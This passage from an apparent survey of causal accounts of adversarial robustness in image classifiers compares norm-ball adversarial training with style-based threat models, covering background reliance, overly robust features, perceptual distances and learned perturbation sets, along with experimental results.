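Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, adapt the same approach by adding noise to a network's internal features. They assume that style is non-robust and content is robust, but these two distinctions need not match. Grass behind a cow is style, but no perturbation of 8/255 will remove it, so it is robust in the norm-ball sense. The bar that distinguishes a 7 from a 1 is content, but a perturbation of 0.3 can add it, so it is non-robust in that sense.

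### Adversarial noise in place of background and colour

*CausalAdv* and related work start with adversarial noise and look for a causal description of it. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026) instead uses adversarial noise to represent non-causal factors in general. The paper is about object detection, the task of finding and labelling the objects in a scene. Its examples of non-causal factors are snow on the road and the colour of a car.

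The paper argues by resemblance that adversarial noise is a type of non-causal factor. Both affect the prediction without having a causal connection with the class. The noise is also imperceptible, and non-causal factors don't usually make objects hard for people to recognize. The paper therefore adds the noise to training images, using FGSM with randomly chosen target labels. It argues that this cannot damage causal factors because people still recognize the objects.

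The second resemblance is loose, since people can see a car's colour but don't need it to recognize the car. The answer about causal factors again relies on the norm-ball assumption. That assumption is plausible for small steps against an ordinary detector, but the paper also reports that training makes the detector more robust to adversarial noise. Attacks on robust networks are more likely to alter what people see, so the assumption may become less plausible as the detector becomes more robust.

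The noise did improve performance under real changes of style. On a dataset of animals in ten kinds of surroundings, two of them held out for testing, it raised the accuracy of three classifiers by 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points. In object detection on foggy street scenes, it raised the score of the paper's own method from 34.8 to 39.1 out of 100. These gains are useful, but they don't show that the noise has anything in common with fog.

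Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, address the background, which is a true style variable. Their method, HICAT, perturbs each training image twice, once to raise the loss and once to lower it. The lower-loss version gives a confident prediction for the network to imitate, but part of that confidence may come from the background. HICAT therefore estimates whether the background helps or misleads, and subtracts part of the background's contribution if it misleads.

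The estimate compares a helper network's confidence in the true label for the whole image, p, with its confidence when noise covers the object, p′. Let s⁺ be the amount by which p exceeds p′, and s⁻ the amount by which p′ exceeds p, with negative values set to 0. The score is

b = (s⁺ − s⁻) / (s⁺ + s⁻ + ξ),

where ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Since s⁺ and s⁻ can't both be positive, b is close to 1 or −1 unless p and p′ are nearly equal. HICAT treats a positive score as a sign that the background is supportive or neutral. Now take a cow on grass with p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.6. The score is close to 1, so the method aims to subtract almost nothing, although the helper network is 60% confident that it sees a cow when it can see only grass.

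HICAT reached 54.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, 1.46 percentage points more than an earlier version that always subtracted the background. A method designed around backgrounds may do better in an ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 for good reasons, but the score doesn't measure how well it handles new backgrounds. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) follows earlier work reporting that adversarial training can even make a network worse at handling shifts in the data.

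| Method | Place of the perturbation | Norm-bounded tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deep CAMA | A manipulation, M | FGSM and PGD on MNIST and two CIFAR-10 classes |
| CausalAdv | Its own variable, E | ℓ∞, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR |
| CiiV | Added to X, with content unchanged by condition | ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 |
| Hua and colleagues | A test of non-robust features, identified with style | FGSM and PGD on three datasets |
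| Zhao and colleagues | M, defined as adversarial noise | FGSM and ℓ2 PGD, ε up to 0.2 |
| HICAT | Added to X, with the background treated separately | ℓ∞, 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet |

### How much of the accounts depends on the assumption

A defender of these accounts can say that the assumption is a good approximation when ε is small. At ε = 8/255, raters in Bartoldson and colleagues' study found 7.3% of CIFAR-10 test images invalid after an attack. A training method can tolerate some wrong labels, and *CausalAdv* is explicitly limited to imperceptible perturbations. This defence is sound for the CIFAR-10 results but doesn't extend to MNIST at ε = 0.3.

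The assumption works less well for explaining errors. Invalid images made up 28% of those on which the attack succeeded, and reliance on style is the wrong explanation when people no longer see the original object either. An account that attributes all adversarial errors to style could therefore be wrong about more than a quarter of a robust network's errors, even at a radius where the assumption holds for most images.

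The better defence is that the causal formalism doesn't require a norm. In *CausalAdv*, B can be any set of valid perturbations. It could be defined as those that leave the oracle's label unchanged, or those that result from changing S while holding C fixed. Deep CAMA needs only a list of manipulations for M, and Tang and colleagues have already stated the condition they need. Some work on attacks has moved in this direction. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) describes CADE, which uses a structural causal model to determine where and how to alter an image.

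E_adv is easy to compute in a norm ball because the attacker can follow the gradient. Replacing the ball would make this harder. If the oracle defines the new set, people must judge each candidate, and if interventions on S define it, the computation requires a usable version of the function that turns content and style into an image. The CausalAdv analysis would also need revision, because it sets aside the first factor, P_θ(s | X̃), on the grounds that style doesn't change, but style does change in the new set.

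If the assumption fails and isn't replaced, Deep CAMA is affected least. Its definition of a valid attack still holds, as do its experiments on shifts and synthetic measurements, and only its results on adversarial noise need new human labels. CausalAdv remains a slightly better form of adversarial training, and its graph of how the perturbed pixels were produced is still correct, but its account of why networks fail would cover only errors on images whose content people can still recognize. Tang and colleagues' derivation holds for every perturbation that meets their condition, but their benchmark scores may also include perturbations that don't. HICAT's measurements of how much a network depends on the background don't involve the norm ball. Luo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class, and accuracy fell for some classes but barely changed or rose for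 others.

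## Whether norm-ball training reduces reliance on style

Causal accounts such as *CausalAdv* attribute adversarial errors to networks' reliance on style. If they are right, a network trained to resist norm-bounded attacks should rely on style less than an ordinary network. Researchers can check this by testing both networks on images in which a style variable, such as the background, no longer matches the label, and comparing how much accuracy each one loses. The result depends largely on how large a change is needed to alter the style feature. Norm-ball training discourages a network from using features that an adversary can alter within the radius, but it can increase reliance on features that the adversary cannot.

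### Features that survive a change of label

A network can do well on test data and still keep its prediction after a perturbation changes the true label. Tramèr and colleagues argue that such a network must be using an overly-robust feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the dataset and remains after perturbations large enough to change the true label.

Their example from MNIST is the number of pixels above 0.5. People can write any digit with a thick or a thin pen, so this number should be of little use for identifying an 8. In MNIST, however, it predicts 8s fairly well. Perturbations of 0.4 also barely change it, because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1 and stay on the same side of 0.5.

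To study such features, they invented a classification problem in which the true class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input contains:

- a content feature x₁ = z/2, whose sign fixes the true label
- a style feature x₂, which equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise
- d weak style features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k

In the real world, k is large. If k is 100, for example, x₂ matches z only 50.5% of the time. But people who assemble datasets tend to leave out unusual inputs, which strengthens the correlation between style and label. Tramèr and colleagues represent this by setting k to 1 + α, where α is small.

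With α = 0.1, x₂ matches z with probability (1 + 1/1.1)/2, or 95.5%. The table compares a classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ with one that uses only the sign of x₂, and it leaves out the small share of wrong labels in the full model.

| ℓ∞ radius | Robust accuracy using content (x₁) | Robust accuracy using style (x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95.5% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 95.5% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 95.5% |
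| 0.99 | 0% | 95.5% |

An attacker can reverse the sign of the content feature, x₁, with a change just over 0.5, but needs a change of more than 1 to reverse the sign of the style feature, x₂. Training therefore favours the content feature at a radius below 0.5 and the style feature at a radius between 0.5 and 1.

The figure of 95.5% comes from comparing each prediction with the original label. At a radius of 0.99, an attacker can reverse x₁, and with it the true label, without changing x₂. The style classifier can then be wrong on every input. Even without an attack, it would be right only 50.5% of the time on inputs outside the curated dataset.

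Norm-ball training does reduce reliance on the weak style features. As in the problem from Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker can reverse these features with tiny shifts, here proportional to 1/√d, so even a small training radius discourages the model from using them. Depending on the radius, the same method can therefore stop a model from relying on one style feature and lead it to rely on another.

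Tramèr and colleagues trained a network at a radius of 0.4, and it gave the original label to 90% of test digits under a PGD attack of the same size, so MNIST evidently contains features that survive a change that large. They suggest that a network can learn to rely on these features because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. Even unlimited data of this kind might not include the grey, partly altered digits needed to correct the network's mistake.

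### Adding rotations and shifts to training

A designer who knows that a feature is style can randomize it in the training data. If x₂ and the weak features took random values, only x₁ would still predict the label.

Tramèr and colleagues added rotations and shifts to adversarial training on MNIST. For each training digit, they generated ten randomly rotated and shifted copies, attacked each one with 40 steps of ℓ∞ PGD, and trained on the most harmful result. The resulting networks agreed with people on digits altered by up to 0.4 more often than networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations alone did.

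The extra transformations also made it harder to reach high robust accuracy at large radii. At radii of 0.25 and above, training converged only if the researchers started at 0.2 and raised the radius in steps of 0.05. They had expected this difficulty because the training adversary now imitated how they had built digits of another class, so the balls around digits of different classes were more likely to overlap.

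At large radii, even the networks trained with rotations and shifts agreed with people less often than an undefended network. This may be because rotations and shifts are only part of style. For example, they barely change how many pixels have ink, so a network could still use the pixel count to recognize 8s.

### How the norm affects the choice of features

The overly-robust features model covers only ℓ∞ attacks. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, compare norms using linear regression. Their output is

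Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W,

where X is a list of Gaussian features with covariance matrix Σ, and W is noise with variance σ_w². The true weights θ* are nonzero only for content features, which they call core features. The remaining features are spurious, since they correlate with the content features but add no information about Y once those are known.

The adversary may change X by any δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and tries to make the squared error as large as possible. The cost of a set of weights θ follows in three steps:

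1. Before the attack, the error r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + σ_w².
2. The adversary can shift the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. By pushing the error further in the direction it already has, the adversary raises the squared error to (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)².
3. The average size of r is c₁σ, where c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.798. Averaging the squared error over the data then gives

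L = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)², with c₂ = 1 − c₁², or about 0.363.

The model has to keep both its ordinary error σ and the size of its weights small, and the attack norm determines how to measure that size. This size, ‖θ‖_q, is the Euclidean length of the weights for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of their absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack.

Older statistical methods penalize the same quantities. Ridge regression penalizes the squared Euclidean length of the weights, and the lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values (*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, 2023). The lasso tends to set many weights to exactly zero, while ridge regression tends to spread weight across correlated features. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) reports that ℓ∞ adversarial training, like the lasso, sets many weights to zero.

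Suppose a content feature and a style feature each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The output is the content feature plus noise with standard deviation 0.1, and the adversary has ε = 0.5.

A model with weights (1, 0) uses only content. Its error is just the noise, so σ is 0.1, and its weights have size 1 under both norms. The cost is

0.363 × 0.01 + (0.798 × 0.1 + 0.5)² = 0.340.

A model with weights (0.5, 0.5) makes larger ordinary errors (σ² = 0.06). The size of its weights, measured in the norm that matters for each attack, falls to 0.707 for an ℓ2 attack but stays at 1 for an ℓ∞ attack.

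| Weights (content, style) | No attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.060 | 0.323 | 0.505 |
| (0.5, 0.167), style feature three times as large | 0.060 | 0.232 | 0.301 |

Without an attack, the content-only model has lower error than one that divides the weight between content and style. Under an ℓ2 attack, dividing the weight reduces the damage the adversary can do by enough to make up for the higher error. Under an ℓ∞ attack, it gives no protection.

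The last row triples the scale of the style feature, so a third of the weight produces the same prediction. The adversary's budget is unchanged, so the style feature is now harder to disturb relative to its size, and relying on it helps even under ℓ∞.

None of these weights is the best possible. Reducing the content-only weight to 0.93 lowers its loss to 0.322 under either norm, slightly below the loss for equal weights under ℓ2. But weights of (0.75, 0.25) have a loss of only 0.273 under ℓ2, so the best model under that norm uses style. Under ℓ∞ with features of equal scale, moving weight from content to style never helps, because it raises the ordinary error and leaves the sum of the weights unchanged.

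Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference as a game between the model and an adversary. If the model uses only content features, an ℓ2 adversary uses its whole budget on them, which leaves the style features undisturbed and therefore more useful. An ℓ∞ adversary can change every feature by ε at once, so attacking content doesn't reduce how much it can change style.

A numerical experiment used two content features and three spurious ones. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the trained model gave the spurious features a larger share of its weight as ε increased. Under ℓ∞, this happened only after the spurious features were scaled up. When the correlation between content and style was broken, models that used all the features did worse than models restricted to content.

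The theorem assumes that content and style occupy separate inputs, which suits a background but not an object's colour. It also describes the average over unlimited data. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* partly addresses the case of finite data. If there are more features than training examples, many sets of weights can fit the data exactly, and the paper proves that adversarial training below a certain radius yields the set with the smallest ‖θ‖_q. Suppose a style feature of ±1 happens to match all the labels in a small dataset. Fitting the labels with it takes half the weight that a content feature of ±0.5 would need, so ℓ∞ training would favour the style feature even at a radius much too small to change the true label.

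### Backgrounds in ImageNet networks

Two earlier papers had found signs that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds. In one of them, *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) added noise to either the object or the background in about 26,000 images from ten classes. To their surprise, adversarially trained ResNets were more sensitive to the background, relative to the object, than ordinary ResNets.

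Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, found the same for ResNets on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They asked online workers whether the five visual features that best predicted each class belonged to the object. The workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious. Some features, such as mountains, were spurious for one class ("marmot") but essential to another ("volcano").

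Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tested their theorem on 20 adversarially trained networks. These were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with five ℓ2 radii, from 0.25 to 5, and five ℓ∞ radii, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They compared these with one network of each type trained without adversarial training.

They first compared two sets of difficult images. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, which affects the object and the background alike. ObjectNet contains photographs people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C roughly in proportion to the drop on ordinary ImageNet images, but reduced accuracy on ObjectNet by more than that.

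The ObjectNet result fits the theory that adversarially trained networks rely more on backgrounds, but it has other possible explanations. The objects also appear at unusual angles, and norm-ball training gives little protection against rotation. Dividing by ImageNet accuracy also doesn't fully account for the networks' lower overall accuracy. The ResNet-50 trained at the largest ℓ2 radius got 56.13% of ordinary ImageNet images right, compared with 75.80% for the ordinary ResNet-50, and a weaker network may lose a larger share of its accuracy on hard images whatever features it uses. An ordinary network with about 56% accuracy would have been a better comparison.

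The remaining tests separate the object from its surroundings:

- The RIVAL10 test uses the ten-class images from the first of the earlier studies. It compares the accuracy lost when noise covers the object with the accuracy lost when noise covers the background, and adjusts for how well each network handles noise in general.
- The Salient ImageNet-1M test makes the same comparison for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the regions that contain the essential features.
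- ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. The "background gap" is how much accuracy falls when the new background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class.
- Waterbirds pastes land birds and water birds onto land or water scenes. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. The gap is the difference in accuracy between matching and mismatched test images.

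| Test | Networks trained in ℓ2 | Networks trained in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10 | Relatively less sensitive to the object | Relatively less sensitive to the object |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Relatively less sensitive to essential features | No such effect |
| ImageNet-9 | Larger gap than the ordinary network in 9 of 10 | Larger gap in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Larger gap in 10 of 10 | Larger gap in 6 of 10 |

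The ℓ2 results consistently contradict the prediction that norm-ball training reduces reliance on style. On ImageNet-9, the ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 radius of 5 lost about 18.9% of its accuracy with random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The gaps on both ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds grew almost steadily with the training radius. The ten networks were of only two types, so they are not ten independent experiments, but ℓ2-trained versions of five other architectures gave similar results.

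For ℓ∞, five out of ten and six out of ten are about what chance would produce. But the absolute gap may understate the effect, because a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose. Differences in accuracy probably don't explain the contrast between the norms, because each ℓ2 network had an ℓ∞-trained counterpart with similar accuracy on ordinary images.

The theorem could explain the mixed ℓ∞ results if backgrounds act as large-scale features in some tests but not others. Moayeri and colleagues suggest this is why the ℓ∞ networks did worse on RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet-1M. With ten classes, the typical backgrounds are very different from one another, so an adversary needs a large change to make one look like another. With 1,000 classes, many backgrounds are similar, so a small change may be enough. However, they did not measure these distances, and they also had to train a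 new final layer on each network for RIVAL10 but used the networks unchanged for Salient ImageNet-1M.

More recently, Luo and colleagues found that confidence-raising perturbations like those in HICAT shifted robust networks' attention from the object towards the background. The shift was larger for a network trained with such perturbations than for one with standard adversarial training. This is further evidence that robust networks use backgrounds, but both networks were robust, so the comparison does not show whether norm-ball training increased reliance on them.

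### A colour cue that raised robust accuracy

Besides measuring how training for robustness affects reliance on style, Moayeri and colleagues added a style cue and measured how it affected robustness.

They made most CIFAR-10 images in the first five classes slightly redder and most in the other five slightly greener, and gave the remaining images the opposite tint. When the cue was strongest, 95% of the images had the expected tint, and when it was weakest, the tint was unrelated to the class. They trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on each version and attacked it on test images with the same mixture of tints.

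Stronger cues led to higher accuracy, both with and without an attack. Under attack, the accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest cues was up to four times the gap on unattacked images. Making half the classes brighter and the other half darker had a similar effect.

The size of the tint probably explains this. It added 0.25 to every value in one colour channel, which is about 64/255, or eight times the usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10. An attacker limited to 8/255 can remove only a small part of it. The tint helps narrow the choice to five classes, and the network can use that information even when noise obscures the object.

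They found a similar effect with real backgrounds. They trained the ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks further on ImageNet-9, either with backgrounds from the object's own class or with random ones. They then attacked each network on the same kind of image. Informative backgrounds raised accuracy for every network, and in nearly all cases the gain was larger under attack.

Robust accuracy can go up because a network has learned a style cue that the adversary can't remove. A higher score on a norm-ball benchmark therefore doesn't by itself show that a new training method makes the network rely more on content. The benchmark's test images usually preserve the correlations in the training data, so a network that relies on such cues can still score well.

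### Style features small enough to attack

Moayeri and colleagues caution that the spurious features in their tests may differ from those in causal explanations of adversarial errors. Those explanations mainly concern faint patterns that people ignore, not visible backgrounds such as grass. Norm-ball training could reduce reliance on the faint patterns while increasing reliance on grass.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) provides good evidence that norm-ball training reduces reliance on faint patterns. One experiment added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 training image, using a different pattern for each class and changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. The pattern is a spurious feature because it predicts the training label perfectly but is unrelated to what the photograph shows. The test photographs had no added patterns.

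| Pattern added to training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| A random pattern for each class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |
| A pattern for each class, designed to fool a network | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |

The ordinary network learned almost nothing except the patterns, and its accuracy on clean photographs fell to about chance. Adversarial training almost completely prevented this. During training, the adversary could cancel a pattern or replace it with that of another class, so the network had to use other features. Random noise of the same maximum size helped much less.

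The training radius has to be large enough to counter the pattern. In similar experiments under ℓ2, a radius of about 0.1 was enough for random patterns, but patterns designed using a network's weaknesses required roughly 0.25 to 0.4.

Another set of experiments used a style feature too large for the adversary to change. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images by placing an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but ordinary networks used only the digit. When Shah and colleagues replaced the digits at random, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing.

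After adversarial training with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 over the whole image, accuracy with random digits was still between 49% and 52%. The scale condition from the linear theorem suggests that training did not help because the digit is the safer feature to use under this attack. A change of 0.3 per pixel seldom makes a 0 look like a 1, but it can badly damage a photograph of a car.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* repeated the experiment, this time letting the adversary change the digit by up to 1 per pixel, enough to replace it entirely. The adversary could not change the photograph. Accuracy with random digits rose to between 88% and 91%, depending on the network. Accuracy with the original digits fell from almost 100% to about 90%, as one would expect from networks that now had to recognize cars and trucks.

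Both cases used the same training method, so the difference in results came from the set of permitted changes. To choose that set, someone had to decide that the digit was style and the photograph was content. No one could have decided this from the images alone, because each half of an image predicted the label perfectly.

A shared perturbation can also direct training towards the background without anyone marking where it is. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose using a single norm-bounded perturbation for all images from one setting, such as photographs of animals on grass. The grass looks much the same in every image while the animals vary, so they expect the shared perturbation to act mostly on the grass. They trained networks on ImageNet objects with backgrounds from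 the correct class, then tested them with random backgrounds. Training with shared perturbations gave 72.6% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training, a small gain in the direction they predicted.

### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on style

Moayeri and colleagues found that some ℓ∞-trained versions of a wider ResNet-50 had smaller background gaps than the ordinarily trained one. Their theorem cannot explain this result, because in its setting ordinary training with unlimited data already gives style features no weight, so adversarial training cannot reduce that weight further.

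*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, from January 2026, studies classification, where even the best linear classifier for the training data may use style. Each input has a content feature, which always agrees with the label, and a style feature, which agrees with probability ζ. Both features contain Gaussian noise. A feature is more separable, meaning easier to classify, if the averages for its two values are farther apart relative to the noise.

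In adversarial training, the classifier and the perturbations keep changing in response to each other, so the paper simplifies the procedure to two stages. It fits a classifier to clean data, uses that classifier to perturb every training example once, then fits a second classifier to the perturbed examples. It compares the two classifiers on test data in which style agrees with the label only half the time.

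According to this analysis, ℓ∞ perturbations improve accuracy on the test data under either of these conditions:

- The correlation between style and label is moderate. The improvement then occurs across a broad range of separabilities.
- The correlation is very strong, but content is easier to classify than style.

If the correlation is very strong and style is easier to classify, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations reduce accuracy. In other settings, accuracy sometimes improved with ℓ2 perturbations, but without a consistent pattern, and the paper attributes these improvements to noise.

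A rough calculation shows why ℓ∞ training can reduce reliance on style. Suppose the content feature averages 2 in the direction of the label, and the style feature averages 2 when it agrees with the label and −2 when it disagrees. If style agrees with the label with probability ζ = 0.7, its overall average is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.01 moves both features by 0.01 against the label. This removes 1.25% of the style feature's average but only 0.5% of the content feature's, because the style average is smaller.

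| Size of average (content, style) | ζ | Share lost by content | Share lost by style |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.7 | 0.5% | 1.25% |
| (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| (1, 3) | 0.95 | 1.0% | 0.4% |

In the first two rows, style loses more of its predictive value than content does, so the second classifier has a reason to rely less on style. In the last row, content loses more. The three rows match the conditions in the paper.

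An ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight in the first classifier. Let τ be the factor by which that classifier discounts the style feature. If the noise has variance 1, the paper's formula for the best linear classifier on clean data is

τ = tanh( ½ log(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − m₁m₂τ/(m₁ + m₂τ²) ),

where m₁ and m₂ are the squared averages of the content and style features. For the first row of the table, both are 4 and τ is about 0.085, so style gets about a twelfth of the weight that content does. An ℓ2 attack of the same overall size therefore falls almost entirely on content, which loses 0.7% of its average while style loses about 0.15%. As in the regression theorem, an ℓ2 adversary concentrates on the features the model uses most, which makes the others more attractive.

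The two-stage procedure leaves out the repeated adjustment between network and adversary, and the paper acknowledges that a full theory of standard adversarial training is still missing. An experiment with new perturbations at every training step produced the same pattern of results. But all of the paper's experiments used linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features. The perturbations were also very small, with an ε of 0.01 compared with averages of 0.5 to 3.

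Applying the conditions to photographs would require measuring how separable their content and style are, which the paper describes as difficult. In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. For a correlation this strong, the analysis predicts that ℓ∞ training will help if the birds are easier to tell apart than the backgrounds and do harm if the backgrounds are easier. Six of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks had a larger gap than the ordinary network, but without a measure of separability, nobody can tell whether this supports the analysis.

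## Threat models built from interventions

A researcher can define a threat model directly in causal terms. For an image x = g(c, s), the adversary may produce any image in the set

S(x) = { g(c, s′) : s′ is an allowed style }.

Threat models built from interventions hold content fixed and replace ε with a limit on s′, such as a number of degrees or a range of brightness. Nobody has the function g for photographs, so researchers have used several substitutes, which differ mainly in where they get information about style.

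### What each threat model penalizes

Take a linear predictor with one content feature and one style feature, whose output is w_c c + w_s s. Changing the features by δ_c and δ_s moves the output by w_c δ_c + w_s δ_s. How far an adversary can push the output depends on which changes the threat model permits:

- In a norm ball of radius ε, the adversary can move it by up to ε‖w‖_q, as in the earlier regression problem, where w = (w_c, w_s). This penalizes both weights.
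- If content is fixed and style can change by at most r, the adversary can move it by up to r|w_s|. The content weight costs nothing.
- If style can change without limit, the worst-case error is infinite unless w_s = 0.

The table extends the earlier regression example, where the features have a correlation of 0.9 and ε = 0.5, to style changes of up to 0.5 and unlimited style changes.

| Permitted change | Penalty | Cost of weights (1, 0) | Cost of weights (0.5, 0.5) |
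|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| ℓ2 ball, 0.5 | 0.5‖w‖₂ | 0.340 | 0.323 |
| ℓ∞ ball, 0.5 | 0.5‖w‖₁ | 0.340 | 0.505 |
| Style only, up to 0.5 | 0.5\|w_s\| | 0.010 | 0.220 |
| Style only, unlimited | Infinite unless w_s = 0 | 0.010 | Infinite |

When only style can change, the content-only predictor costs no more than it does without an adversary, while the divided predictor gets worse.

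### Perceptual distances

The smallest departure from the norm ball is to keep a radius but measure distance differently. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use LPIPS, a distance based on the internal values of an image classifier. They run an image through the network, normalize the values at each layer, and join them into one long list φ(x). The distance between two images is

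d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

Perceptual adversarial training perturbs the training images with a faster version of an attack that raises the classifier's loss while penalizing any distance beyond ε.

To check LPIPS distance against human perception, researchers showed online workers an original photograph and an attacked one, each for a second, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 judgments covering seven kinds of attack. When LPIPS was computed from the internal values of AlexNet, an older image classifier, the average distance for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. Even LPIPS computed from an untrained network matched people's judgments better than ℓ2 distance did.

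Laidlaw and colleagues then trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against five attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, spatial distortion, recolouring, and changes to the JPEG encoding. The best perceptually trained network withstood all five on 32.5% of images, although it had not trained against any of these attacks. Networks trained against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks did so on 12.3% and 0.5% of images, respectively. The perceptually trained network was less accurate than the ℓ∞-trained one against the ℓ∞ attack alone, at 45.0% compared with 55.7%. Their strongest perceptual attack reduced the perceptually trained network's accuracy to 2.4%.

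This is good evidence that a better distance can protect against several kinds of change at once. But the threat model is meant to cover only changes that people can't see, so it still excludes the difference between photographs of a car at noon and at dusk. The workers also judged only whether two images differed, not what they showed, so we can't use their answers to find where true labels change. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a distance that ordered every image correctly would amount to a perfect classifier.

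### Learning changes from pairs of images

Two photographs of a scene, taken before and after changing the lamp, differ in style by construction. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use such pairs to learn a set of permitted changes.

Their model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three parts. An encoder looks at both images and summarizes the change between them as a short list of numbers z. A decoder g tries to rebuild the second image from z and the first image. A third network sees only the first image and predicts which values of z are likely, and training keeps the encoder's values close to that prediction. The learned set is then

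S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

with z measured relative to the predicted values. There is still a norm ball, but it now limits the description of the change instead of the pixels.

Wong and Kolter propose two tests of a learned set. For each real pair, the set around the first image should contain something very close to the second image and give the second image a high probability. They prove that the set passes both tests if the autoencoder is trained well enough.

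Neither test rules out changes of content. A set containing every possible image would pass the first test perfectly. The second test penalizes sets that are much too wide, but it uses an average, so a few images of the wrong class would hardly affect the result, even though an adversary searches the set for those images.

They first learned a set of changes from 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption applied to CIFAR-10 images. The table shows accuracy on clean images, on these corruptions, on three corruptions left out of training, and under the worst change in the learned set at the largest radius tested.

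| Training | Clean | Corrupted | New corruptions | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 23.6% |
| With the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| With random samples from the set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, within the set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

The learned set improved accuracy even on corruptions that were not used to build it. Random samples worked as well as adversarial ones except in the last column, where adversarial training has an advantage because the same set is used for training and testing.

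The lighting results were more mixed. The data covered about a thousand scenes, each under 25 kinds of lighting, and the task was to identify the material at each point in the image. Worst-case accuracy was 27.1% with training directly on the photographs and 35.4% with adversarial training within the learned set. But on the real lighting changes in the test set, adversarial training was less accurate than direct training, at 41.7% compared with 45.2%.

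### Penalizing variation within one object

Groups of images can also be used without a generator. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, group images that show the same object and have the same label, such as several photographs of one person wearing glasses. Any difference between a network's outputs for these images presumably comes from style. Their method, CoRe, adds a penalty for it:

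loss + λ · (average variance of the network's output within a group)

The linear case shows why this works. Suppose the pixels equal a function of content plus W s, where the matrix W describes how each style variable affects each pixel. Two photographs of the same object then differ by W(s₁ − s₂), and the outputs of a predictor with pixel weights θ differ by θᵀW(s₁ − s₂). If the groups contain differences in every style direction, the penalty vanishes only when θᵀW = 0, which extends the condition w_s = 0 to many pixels and style variables.

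Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove that, in this setting, ordinary logistic regression has infinite loss under unlimited style shifts. As the dataset grows and λ becomes very large, CoRe approaches the lowest worst-case loss that any such predictor can achieve. They also show that, for small shifts, the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the loss within groups. This corresponds to the penalty r|w_s|, with r measured relative to how much style already varies in the data.

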